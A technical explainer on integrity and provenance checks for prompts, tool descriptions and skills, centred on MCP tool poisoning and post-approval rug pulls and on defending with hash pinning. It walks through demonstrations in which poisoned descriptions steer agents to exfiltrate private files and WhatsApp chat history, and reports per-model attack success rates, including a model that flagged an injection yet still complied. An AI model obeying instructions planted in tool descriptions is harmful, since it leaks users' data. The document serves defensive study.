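# Integrity and provenance verification for prompts, tool descriptions, schemas and other non-code text in AI systems

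## Why text that a model reads needs integrity checks, and what each check proves

Integrity verification means checking that a file is the same as the one somebody approved. Provenance verification means checking where it came from. Software distributors routinely do both for programs. Phones refuse apps that lack a valid signature, and package managers compare each download with a recorded digest, a short value computed from the file. AI systems built on large language models also depend on many non-code artefacts, which are text or structured data that a model reads and acts on but that no computer executes. Examples include a developer's standing instructions for the model, an outside company's descriptions of the tools it may use, and a folder of task instructions shared by a stranger on the internet. Anyone who edits these artefacts can change what the system does, and most are distributed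 without the signatures and records that accompany code. The problem is worst for agents, which are models that can take actions, because one changed sentence can lead an agent to send an email or delete a file.

### How text reaches the model

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (short chunks of text, usually a word or part of one) called the context. Before each reply, software builds the context by joining the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any tool definitions, the earlier conversation and the user's new message. The model uses all of it to compute the next token, adds that token, and repeats. Special markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this weighting is only a learned tendency. A tool description can influence the output, unlike a comment in a program, which the compiler discards.

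According to Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools*, the company's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt, with the tool definitions first. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar arrangement, in which tool definitions go into the system message, take up context and are billed as input tokens. A third party's tool description therefore sits beside the developer's instructions, in the part of the context that models are trained to obey most.

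The wording of tool descriptions and system prompts strongly affects how models use tools. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested edits to tool descriptions alone, such as lengthening them, adding a usage example or adopting a more professional tone. When several edits were combined, both models in that comparison used the edited tool more than eleven times as often as its unedited competitor. Those are 2025 models and the ratio has probably changed since, but Anthropic still calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". Anthropic also tells developers, in *Tool use with Claude*, that adding one sentence to the system prompt asking the model to investigate with its tools before it answers makes tool calls more frequent.

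Five sorts of artefact come up again and again:

- A system prompt, such as those Anthropic publishes for its chat models. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, remarked that one can often read such a prompt as a list of things the model used to do before somebody told it not to.
- A tool definition. The weather example in Anthropic's guide has a name (get_weather), a one-line description of what the tool does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs. The schema contains more prose, explaining what to put in the location field.
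- A skill, which is a folder of instructions headed by a file named SKILL.md. One might explain how a company formats its expense reports and include a script that adds up the totals.
- Documentation, such as the quick-start page of a software library, which a coding agent fetches before it writes code that uses the library.
- A prompt template, which is fixed text with gaps for software to fill. Anthropic's tool prompt is itself one, with a set opening sentence and gaps for the tool definitions and the developer's prompt.

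Many tool definitions now arrive over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications with outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or belong to someone else across the internet. The client is the part of an AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor, that communicates with servers. The client sends a tools/list request, the server returns its tool definitions, and the client puts them into the model's context. In the July 2026 revision's example exchange (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the reply contains a weather tool much like Anthropic's. When the model produces a tool call, the client forwards it as a tools/call request, the server carries it out, and the result goes back into the context.

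The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to vary with the client's credentials, so an auditor and a customer may receive different lists. Each tool definition has a name and an input schema, and can also have a title, a description, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. None of these fields is a digest or a signature.

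### Five ways an artefact goes wrong

Text can go wrong at the same points as software, which has a longer record of incidents. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, lists a known attack for each stage between producer and user, and these attacks include a precedent for every failure relevant here.

A malicious author writes something harmful from the start. SpySheriff, for example, was malware that its producer offered as anti-spyware software. Similarly, a skill can advertise one task but contain instructions for another. In both cases, the user receives exactly what the author meant to send, with no tampering.

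A publisher is hijacked when an outsider takes over an honest author's account, keys or servers. At Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage location from which users downloaded, so the name and location looked correct to them.

Alteration in distribution happens after publication, to the copy on its way to the user. A researcher once ran mirrors of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which covers models and datasets, considers interception in transit, a compromised hub, and tampering with files already in the user's storage. A folder of text files is vulnerable to all of these attacks and is far easier to edit convincingly than a trained model.

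A post-approval change, or rug pull, replaces an artefact that the user has already accepted. In the event-stream case, an attacker who controlled a harmless software dependency published a malicious version of it without a matching change to the public source code. Changing a tool description on a remote MCP server is even easier, because the server can return different text on the next request. If the new description contains instructions that steer the model against the user's interest, this is called tool poisoning.

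Impersonation relies on a trusted name. One attacker uploaded a malicious package under a name close to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool, and waited for people to mistype. MCP is exposed to this because server names need not be unique, and the specification tells clients not to rely on them to tell servers apart. An artefact's description can also falsely claim that a trusted source endorses it. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) had a model choose among five skills based on their descriptions and permissions, and added invented endorsements such as "Official Skill" to the malicious ones. The model picked a malicious skill for 45.64% of queries, whereas random choice would give 20% if one skill in five is malicious. Cruder descriptions that tried to command the model succeeded only 4.69% of the time. The paper names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the choosing model in its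 set-up and Gemini 1.5 Flash in its results, so it is unclear which generation of models these figures describe.

The categories overlap. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account will usually then make a post-approval change, and event-stream could go in either category. They are worth separating because different checks catch them.

### Digests, signatures, attestations and logs

A hash function turns data of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. To check a text, the user stores the digest of the approved version, computes the digest of each new delivery and compares it with the stored one. Structured data must first be canonicalised, or rewritten into one agreed byte form, because a stray space changes the digest just as a new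 instruction does.

Gan and Ghodsi name two properties that a hash function needs. It must be impractical to find an input that produces a given digest, and impractical to find two inputs with the same digest. The second property protects against an author who prepares a harmless text and a harmful text with the same digest, submits the first for review and ships the second. Even with a perfect hash function, the verifier still needs to know where the reference digest came from. If a website hosts both the file and its digest, anyone who can replace the file can also replace the digest.

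A digital signature ties the digest to a key. The signer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Signing software hashes the text and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient hashes the text that arrived and uses the public key to check the signature against the new digest. Any change to the text makes the check fail, and nobody without the private key can produce a new signature that passes. A passing check therefore proves that a holder of the private key signed this exact text. The recipient still has to find out whose key it is, and anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

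A signature alone also does not show what the signer was vouching for. She may have written the text, reviewed it, or only run an upload script that signs everything in the folder. An attestation is a signed statement that specifies this, for example that a certain build service produced the file with this digest from that revision of the source. These statements make up a provenance record. As Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, a valid signature does not prove that the claims are true or that they include every relevant fact.

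A transparency log is a public record in which new entries can be added but old ones are never altered or deleted. Such logs typically use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single top digest remains. With that top digest and a few from lower down (about twenty for a log of a million entries), anyone can confirm that a given entry is in the log. Changing an old entry changes the top digest, which outside monitors can notice. The log can't prevent someone from signing with a stolen key, but the key's owner can discover the theft by checking the log for signatures they didn't make.

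### How code gets this protection today

Sigstore is an open-source project, under the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation, that removes most of the work of managing keys. The signer's software creates a key pair in memory, and the signer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google, Microsoft or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a short-lived certificate that binds the account to the public key. The software signs the artefact, discards the private key and records the digest, signature and certificate in a transparency log called Rekor. To verify the artefact later, a user checks the signature, the certificate, the presence of the log entry, and whether the certificate contains the expected identity. This last check is the easiest to skip, but without it an impersonator's signature passes. A hijacked account is harder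 to detect. Sigstore's *Security Model* for Fulcio treats a valid login token as sufficient proof that someone owns an email address, so a thief with access to the account gets a genuine certificate. To make such misuse visible, clients must reject any certificate missing from Fulcio's public log, and Sigstore advises account owners to monitor the Rekor log for their own identity.

in-toto supplies the format for the statements. In its original form it treats production as a series of steps, each with a signed record, so that a verifier can check that the expected steps led to the file in hand. Its later Attestation Framework defines a statement with a subject (one or more artefacts, with their digests), a predicate type and a predicate, which is the claim itself. The maintainers of in-toto also publish vetted predicates for common cases. The subject does not have to be a program. Kainan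 and Hershman propose statements in this format about the AI agent sessions behind a code change, although their paper describes the components without reporting them in operation, and a SKILL.md file could be a subject just as easily.

The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) wraps such a statement. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows its three parts: an encoded payload, a payload type and a list of signatures. The type keeps a verifier from accepting a signature made for one kind of data as valid for another, as cilock's *DSSE and in-toto* explains. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends putting an in-toto statement inside a DSSE envelope. Sigstore can wrap the envelope in a bundle that also contains the certificate or public key the verifier needs.

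SLSA sets levels for how trustworthy a provenance record is. At level 1 of its Build Track, the record exists but, according to Wiz's *What is the SLSA Framework?*, it is unsigned, so an attacker can alter it undetected. Level 2 requires signed provenance, and level 3 requires a build platform that is much harder to subvert. Version 1.2 added a Source Track, which covers the source's change history and the controls on who may change it. The Source Track seems more useful for prompts and tool descriptions, because such text often goes directly from an editor to its users and has no build to attest. SLSA does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software.

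### Is it unchanged, who issued it, and is it safe to follow?

People tend to confuse whether a text is unchanged, who issued it, and whether a model should follow it. A digest can settle the first question, and a signature checked against an expected identity can settle the second, but cryptography cannot settle the third. The operators of PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, warn users in its *Security model* that an attestation shows where a package came from but is not by itself a reason to trust it.

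In a hypothetical example, a real company publishes a weather tool and ends its description with an instruction to include the user's recent messages in the location field along with the city. The company signs the whole tool definition through Sigstore. A client then runs every check. The digest matches, the signature verifies, the certificate names the company's account, and the log contains the entry. These results are all correct, because the company did issue this text and nobody has changed it since. The next forecast request still sends out the user's messages. To prevent that, somebody has to read the description and notice that a forecast doesn't require them.

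Safety is harder to judge for text than for code in one respect. A program does much the same thing on every machine of the same kind, but the effect of a sentence depends on which model reads it and what else is in the context. A description that a reviewer correctly judges safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

The table lists the five failures against the checks. In it, "digest" means a comparison with the stored digest of an approved version, and "signature" means a check against an expected identity.

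| Failure | Digest | Signature | Provenance record | Content review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious author | Misses it: the approved text is already harmful | Misses it: the author signs validly | Misses it, but helps to trace the author afterwards | Can catch it, if the reviewer sees the full text |
| Hijacked publisher | Flags the new version, but only for users who approved an earlier one | Catches a thief who has only the upload password; misses one who can also sign | Often catches it, through an unexpected source or build; misses a thief who controls the real source | Can catch it |
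| Alteration in distribution | Catches it, if the stored digest came by a separate route | Catches it | Catches it | Can catch it, but only by examining the delivered copy |
| Post-approval change | Catches every change, harmless ones included | Misses it when the publisher signs the new version | Shows who made the change and when, but not whether it is benign | Can catch it, if someone repeats the review |
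| Impersonation of a trusted name | Misses it on first use: there is no earlier version to compare | Catches it; a client that accepts any valid signature misses it | Helps, if the user knows the real source | Weak: the text may be a faithful copy of the original |

Badhe and Tiwari tested how well cryptographic checks and other fixed rules keep malicious skills out of a repository, with and without a language model that checks meaning. They used 327 harmless skills from a public collection and six types of malicious submission. Three types were structural: a missing signature, contents altered after signing, and an old vulnerable version in place of a patched one. The other three were semantic: excessive permissions, misleading metadata, and concealed instructions. The fixed rules, which covered signatures, hashes, versions, permissions and suspicious patterns, let in 52.9% of the malicious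 skills. The language model, which compared each skill's instructions with its description and permissions, let in 42.9% on its own and rejected 20% of the harmless skills. Together, the two let in 7.9% and rejected the same 20% of harmless skills.

If the combined system rejects whatever either stage rejects, as the paper describes, these figures imply that both stages would have rejected only about 12% of the malicious skills, so the two methods mostly catch different ones. The 52.9% is weak evidence about any real marketplace, though, because half the attack types in the test were ones that signatures and hashes cannot detect. That made a result near one half almost inevitable, and attackers who simply sign their own work would presumably get through far more often. The false alarms are also a practical problem, because a marketplace that rejects one legitimate skill in five will be under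 pressure to switch the filter off.

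## Tool descriptions changed after approval in the Model Context Protocol

Users usually approve an MCP server once, but its operator can change the tool definitions at any time. An attacker can therefore publish a useful tool, wait until people have approved it, and then change a sentence in its description, all without breaking into an account or intercepting a download.

### From the server's reply to the model's context

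Suppose a user adds a remote server that offers a weather tool. An encrypted connection protects the server's tools/list reply in transit, so the text very likely came from that server. But the client can't check whether it is the same text someone reviewed earlier, because it has no approved copy to compare it with.

The client may then ask the user for approval. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, lets each application design its own dialog. Applications "should" make clear which tools they expose to the model, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. A dialog that lists only the tools' names would arguably satisfy this recommendation. Descriptions are typically hidden from users, according to *mcp tool poisoning* (Beurer-Kellner, 2025), so many people approve a tool without seeing the text that the model will read.

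Once the client puts a tool's definition into the context, the description can affect anything the model does, even if the model never calls that tool. The security firm Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" in *Jumping the line* (2025), because the description takes effect before the user has a tool call to approve or refuse.

When the model produces a tool call, many clients show a second dialog with the tool's name and arguments. This dialog is useful because a user might notice a password in the location field of a weather tool. But it doesn't show the text that prompted the call. If a poisoned description has steered the model towards a different, trusted tool, the user sees only the trusted tool's name and arguments.

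When the client later fetches the tool list again, the new definitions follow the same path, often without another approval dialog because the user has already approved the server. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, traced this path through the source code of eleven agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. All eleven passed descriptions from the server's reply into the model's context without validation, and none compared a new list with the previous one. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes client applications that similarly trust the definitions they receive from servers and pass to the model.

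Shaikh and Montaruli also found that the frameworks request the list at most once per session. A check therefore has to store its digests between sessions, because if it kept them only in memory, it would never have an earlier version to compare.

### Invariant Labs' two demonstrations

In April 2025, the AI security company Invariant Labs made the problem widely known with two demonstrations on its own test set-ups. The first, *MCP Security Notification* (2025), introduced the term "tool poisoning" and named Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those susceptible.

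The demonstration used a tool that added two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents along with the numbers. Willison explained that the model sent the contents through an extra parameter of the tool. The user saw a request to confirm an addition, in a dialog that didn't show the full arguments.

The description in that case was harmful from the start and did not change after approval, so a check against a stored digest would have passed. Someone reading the whole description would easily have caught the problem, since a tool that adds numbers has no need for private files.

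Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed a real case of a tool description changing after approval. The agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server, which could read the user's messages and send new ones, and to an attacker's server, which at first offered only a tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the attacker's server supplied a different description for it on a later start. The new description told the model to use the WhatsApp server to send messages containing the user's chat history to the attacker's number.

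The user then asked the agent to do something ordinary with WhatsApp, and saw a confirmation request for WhatsApp's own sending tool. The stolen history was in the message argument, but a long run of spaces pushed it out of view. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because the message went out from the user's own account. The attacker's tool never had to run, because its description was enough to manipulate the agent.

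A client that had stored a digest of the fact-of-the-day tool's description would have detected the change before the model read the new text. A digest of the WhatsApp tools would not have helped, because nobody altered them. Clients therefore have to pin the tool descriptions of every connected server, including servers that seem trivial. A signature on the fact-of-the-day tool would not have exposed the attack, because the attacker was the tool's genuine publisher and could have signed the new text.

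Invariant Labs also showed a variant that needs no malicious server. Dhanave (2025) explains in *WhatsApp MCP exploited* that the instructions arrive in an ordinary WhatsApp message, so the attacker only needs to be able to message the user. Checking tool definitions can't help because they all stay exactly as approved.

### CVE-2025-54136: an approval tied to a name

Cursor had a closely related flaw involving a different file, mcp.json. Cursor reads this configuration file to find a project's MCP servers and the command for starting each one that runs on the user's machine. Teams often keep the file in a shared code repository, where any collaborator with write access can edit it.

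Cursor asked the user to approve each server in the file, but it tied the approval to the server's name and not to its command. An attacker with write access could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command under the same name. Cursor would run the new command when the colleague next opened the project, without asking again. Researchers at the security company Check Point found the flaw and called it MCPoison. The public vulnerability record lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. Version 1.3 fixed it by asking for approval again whenever the entry changes.

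Asking for approval again after each edit to mcp.json was the right fix for that file, but it doesn't cover tool definitions. A remote server's configuration entry contains little more than an address, and the operator can rewrite every description behind that address without touching the entry. A local server can also change its descriptions without an edit to the file if it selects which one to send at start-up. The fact-of-the-day server did this, so the fix wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

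The flaw was also more serious than a poisoned description because it let the attacker run programs directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* assumes that a malicious local server can already execute any code because the user has run it. On that view, the wording of a local server's descriptions is a minor concern. A remote server has no such access to the user's machine, and it influences the agent mainly through its descriptions and tool results.

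### How often models follow a poisoned description

The best-known early measurement is MCPTox, which Wang and colleagues released in 2025. They tested 20 agents with attacks built around 45 real MCP servers, and the highest success rate was 72.8%, as Shaikh and Montaruli report. The models behind those agents are now more than a year old. MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model produced the harmful tool call, whether or not the call had any effect.

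Shaikh and Montaruli cite other figures that are as high or higher. Li and colleagues reached 84.2% with attacks in which the poisoned tool never runs, as in the WhatsApp case. Liu and colleagues found a rate close to 100% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. These studies, too, count compliance, and each used its own attacks, so the differences between their figures don't show a trend.

Shaikh and Montaruli's own, more recent experiment also ran the tools. On 22–24 July 2026 they tested 18 models in twelve set-ups (the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain API) against 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Each run connected the agent to a legitimate server with five working tools and to a malicious server with poisoned definitions. The agent received a harmless task and had access to a file containing a secret. A separate web server, standing in for the attacker's, recorded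 any request it received.

An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call that was aimed at the attacker's address or contained the secret, or if the web server received a request. By that measure, attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs. This average depends heavily on which models were tested, and the differences between models are much more informative. The table shows a selection of the results by model.

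| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The 2,113 attacks counted as successful varied in how much harm they did. The secret demonstrably reached the web server in only 255 of them, and another 487 produced a request without the secret. About half were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing onwards. In a real attack, such calls could still expose data, because the attacker runs that server and can read any arguments the agent supplies.

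More capable models may be easier to attack because they follow instructions more reliably, wherever the instructions come from. Shaikh and Montaruli share this worry, but their results support it only in part. Mistral's newer large model did about twice as badly as its predecessor, while Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones. If skill at following instructions were decisive, both families should have got worse. Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference is more likely due to each company's investment in safety training, though they did not test this directly.

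Even the good results call for some caution because all the models faced the same attacks, drawn from published techniques, and some may have been trained on similar ones. An attacker who adapts the wording to one model could do better. A model can also recognize an attack without resisting it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads) but still made the harmful call.

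The choice of framework mattered less. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence, and where the choice did affect results, the reason was usually accidental. In nine of the twelve set-ups, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. The rate for Pydantic AI was 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name.

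Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length when the client first receives a description. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 ordinary descriptions. Six of those nine told the model to use another tool from the same server, which is normal in a description but also resembles many attacks. They also recommended comparing digests, but left evaluating change detection for future work.

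The experiment did not distinguish between tool descriptions poisoned after approval and those poisoned from the start. This should make little difference to the model, which reads only the current text and has nothing in its context to show that the description changed. A client that had stored a digest of the approved description would detect the change and could block the new text before the model read it.

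### What the July 2026 revision requires

The current version of the Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026, a few days after that experiment. It gives clients two ways to keep up with changes in a server's tools, but neither checks the text.

The first is a change notification. A server that supports these should send one when its list of available tools changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The specification's example message contains no old text, new text or digest, and only prompts the client to request the list again. The rule doesn't specify whether a reworded description counts as a change to the list. More importantly, a malicious server can change a description without sending a notification.

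The second is a cache lifetime, which each tools/list reply now includes as the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat it as fresh, such as 300,000, or five minutes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), this number is a hint about when to fetch again, and the server may change its tools before the time runs out, although the maintainers' announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) promised that clients would "know exactly how long" a list is fresh. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the feature aimed to reduce unnecessary requests. Clients may ignore the hint, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, which documents the official Python library.

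Caching can spread a bad tool definition. If a server marks its reply "public", a gateway may store one copy and give it to all its users. But a company could also check digests at the gateway, so that one comparison protects all of those users.

Two smaller changes would make such a comparison easier. The list must no longer vary between connections, and servers should return the tools in a consistent order. A digest of the whole list then wouldn't change just because the tools were reordered. The stated reasons for the consistent order are better caching and lower costs, not integrity.

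The Model Context Protocol's tools page does not require a signature or digest for tool definitions, or new approval when they change. The protocol's *Key Changes*, which lists differences from the November 2025 version, has no entry on any of these. Most of the security work in this revision went into authorization, which governs how clients log in and which credentials they may use where. Authorization does not prevent the right server from sending a poisoned description to a client that has logged in correctly.

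The same page has one strict rule about trust. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, such as a label saying that the tool only reads data, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The page has no similar rule for the tool's description, even though the model relies on the description to decide what to do.

The protocol can impose checks at this stage. Clients that connect over the web must discard any tool definition containing a malformed instruction about HTTP headers. They should also log a warning with the tool's name and the reason. A rule for definitions that differ from the approved version could use the same mechanism.

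The Model Context Protocol's earlier *Security Best Practices* (2025) discusses how hijacked sessions can lead to unexpected changes in a user's tools. An outsider who obtained a session identifier could trigger a change in the tool list and leave the client with tools the user didn't know about. The July revision removed protocol-level sessions, so this attack is no longer possible, but the server's operator can still change anything.

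### Why the maintainers leave the duty to clients

Shaikh and Montaruli told the team behind MCP's official software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to build clients and servers, about the lack of protection against post-approval changes. The team rejected the report. In its view, the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The host is the application that contains the client.

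The team is right about notifications, since a malicious server can't be relied on to announce its changes. But a digest comparison doesn't depend on the server's honesty, because the client computes the digest from the text it receives and can detect a change the server didn't announce. The WhatsApp demonstration defeated review of tool calls by making the harmful call look like a routine request from a trusted tool.

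The maintainers explained their reasoning in the Model Context Protocol's blog post on annotations. When annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it, based on what the client knows about the server. A company that runs its own internal server has good reason to believe its annotations, while someone who has installed an unknown server from the internet has very little. For guarantees, the maintainers recommend controls outside the model, such as network restrictions and sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach.

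This is a sensible argument about whether to believe a label, and it applies to descriptions too, but a client can check whether the text has changed without knowing anything about the server. The maintainers' stronger objection would be that honest developers often reword descriptions, and if every correction produced a dialog, users would soon approve them without reading. The blog post notes that developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction. It also concedes that most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust, an assumption that a post-approval change exploits.

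A client might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool that a trusted server annotates as read-only. If an attacker later takes over that server, they can add the same annotation to a tool that deletes files, and the client will run it without asking for confirmation. A digest of the description alone would not detect this change, so the digest needs to cover the whole tool definition.

Other developers have also declined this responsibility. LangChain, which makes the most widely used of the tested frameworks, told Shaikh and Montaruli that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, so an attacker would already have to control one. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers, though it agreed to make this clearer in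 its documentation. Vetting a server at installation, while reasonable, does not protect users against text that the operator changes later.

The US National Security Agency argues in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that patches at the interface won't solve MCP's security problems, which require rework starting with the protocol's design. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, thinks the July revision instead shifted enforcement from the protocol to the people who build and run the applications. Those people were already responsible for enforcement on tool definitions. Two proposals would change this. Under SEP-1766, clients would pin definitions by digest, and under ETDI, publishers would sign them.

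## Pinning tool definitions by hash

A client can detect changes made to a tool definition after the user approved it, without the server's cooperation. It stores a digest of the definition at approval and compares it with the digest of every later version. Security engineers call this pinning, and several free tools already do it. The checks add little delay. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) measured about one millisecond per tool listing for a proxy (a program that sits between client and server) that does such checks. Deciding which fields the digest should cover, and what to do when an honest developer rewords a description, is harder.

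### The procedure step by step

Spinov, in *MCP Tool Drift*, fits the whole procedure into about 40 lines of Python:

1. Select the fields to cover, such as the name, description and input schema.
2. Rewrite them in canonical form.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the result.
4. When the user approves the tool, store the digest under the server's identity and the tool's name.
5. Each time the server sends its tool list, repeat the first three steps on what arrived.
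6. If the new digest matches the stored one, pass the definition to the model. If not, block the tool or ask the user again.

If a tool definition's hash doesn't match the pinned one, the client has to refuse calls to the tool and also withhold the new definition from the model, because a poisoned description can affect the model even if it never calls the tool. Ameur and colleagues built a proxy that does both.

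The comparison must also cover tools that have no stored digest. Spinov's script reports added and removed tools as well as changed ones, but the search query in trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* skips any tool without a baseline, so it would miss a poisoned tool added after approval. Spinov's script, however, stores digests by tool name, so if a server sends two tools with the same name, the script checks only the second. A client should reject such a list.

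The server's identity in step 4 should include its address. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official MCP registry, a public directory, had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine. But if an attacker took over the name and served the same definitions from a new host, every tool's digest would still match.

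### Canonical form, with an example

A server can write the same JSON record with its fields in any order and any amount of space between them. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which converts these variants to a single form. JCS removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name (including objects inside other objects), and writes each number and string in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. It keeps the order of lists, because that order can matter. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but several open-source implementations exist.

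Suppose a user approves this definition, A:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The next day the server runs on a new software library and sends B:

```json
{"inputSchema": {"required": ["location"], "type": "object",
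  "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}}},
 "name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Get the current weather for a city."}
```

Both have the same canonical form, which is a single line:

```json
{"description":"Get the current weather for a city.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"location":{"type":"string"}},"required":["location"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_weather"}
```

C denotes canonicalisation and H denotes SHA-256. Then C(A) = C(B), so H(C(A)) = H(C(B)) = d₁, and the client accepts B silently. On the third day the server sends A′, in which "current" has become "latest". C(A′) differs from C(A) by one word, but H(C(A′)) = d₂, which has no visible relation to d₁. The client therefore has to store the old text as well as the digest to show the user what changed.

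JCS does not interpret schemas. If a tool requires both "city" and "country", swapping their order in the schema's list of required fields changes the digest and raises a false alarm, even though the meaning is the same. JCS also leaves accented letters unchanged, so the two ways Unicode can encode "é" produce different digests despite looking identical on screen. That seems right for this purpose, since the model may process the two encodings differently.

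Duplicate fields are more dangerous because different programs may read different copies. If a record contains two descriptions, a checker could approve a harmless one while the model receives the other. RFC 8785 forbids duplicates. A client should also hash the same parsed record it passes to the model.

Two programs that compare digests must follow the same rules. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, wrongly flagged 34 of 781 records as out of date because one program trimmed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other did not. Spinov's script would raise a similar false alarm if a schema's limit changed from 10 to 10.0, even though JCS treats the two as the same number.

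### Which fields the digest has to cover

A hash of the description alone misses changes to the rest of a tool's definition. Ameur and colleagues built a test server that kept a file-reading tool's name and description but changed its input schema during a session. The new schema dropped a sandbox restriction and added a webhookUrl argument, which can specify a web address to send data to. mcp-scan, a security scanner from Invariant Labs and Snyk, gave no warning because it hashed only descriptions. It also used MD5, even though researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash. The developers of mcp-scan removed pinning in version 0.4.6.

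Honest developers also make schema changes like this. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that can run commands on the user's computer, added an argument that lets the agent choose which shell interprets a command. A user who had set rules for commands in one shell could no longer rely on them.

Spinov's script and mcpseal, a free command-line tool, hash the name, description and input schema. So does the scheme in Assay's *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026), which sometimes adds a server label. This combination catches the changes above but misses others:

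| Change after approval | Why it can matter |
|---|---|
| Title | The client may show it in the approval dialog or pass it to the model |
| Annotations | A tool that deletes files can acquire a read-only label, and the client may then skip confirmation |
| Output schema | It contains descriptive text, which some clients may pass to the model |
| Extra metadata (the _meta field) | Its effect depends on what the client does with it |
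| A document that the schema refers to | The digest covers the document's address but not its contents |

Hashing the whole definition would catch the first four, but a server that puts a timestamp or request number in its metadata would trigger an alarm every time it listed its tools. Spinov left the other fields out partly for this reason. A safer compromise is to delete any field the digest doesn't cover before the client or the model can use it.

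The last row concerns JSON Schema's $ref keyword, which lets a schema point to another document for part of its contents. The location field in the weather tool could point to a file on the operator's website. If the client fetches that file and shows it to the model, the operator can rewrite the field's description without changing the tool's digest. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol allows any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12, and its list of changes mentions new requirements for resolving $ref. Regardless of those requirements, a pinning tool can protect itself by rejecting external references, or by fetching the document at approval, hashing it with the rest of the definition and using that copy from then on.

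The same revision's rule on tool order is only a recommendation, so a client can't rely on it. trackr.live reports false alarms from hashing the raw response, partly because servers may split long lists across several pages. A digest of the whole list also doesn't show which tool changed. Hashing each tool separately avoids both problems.

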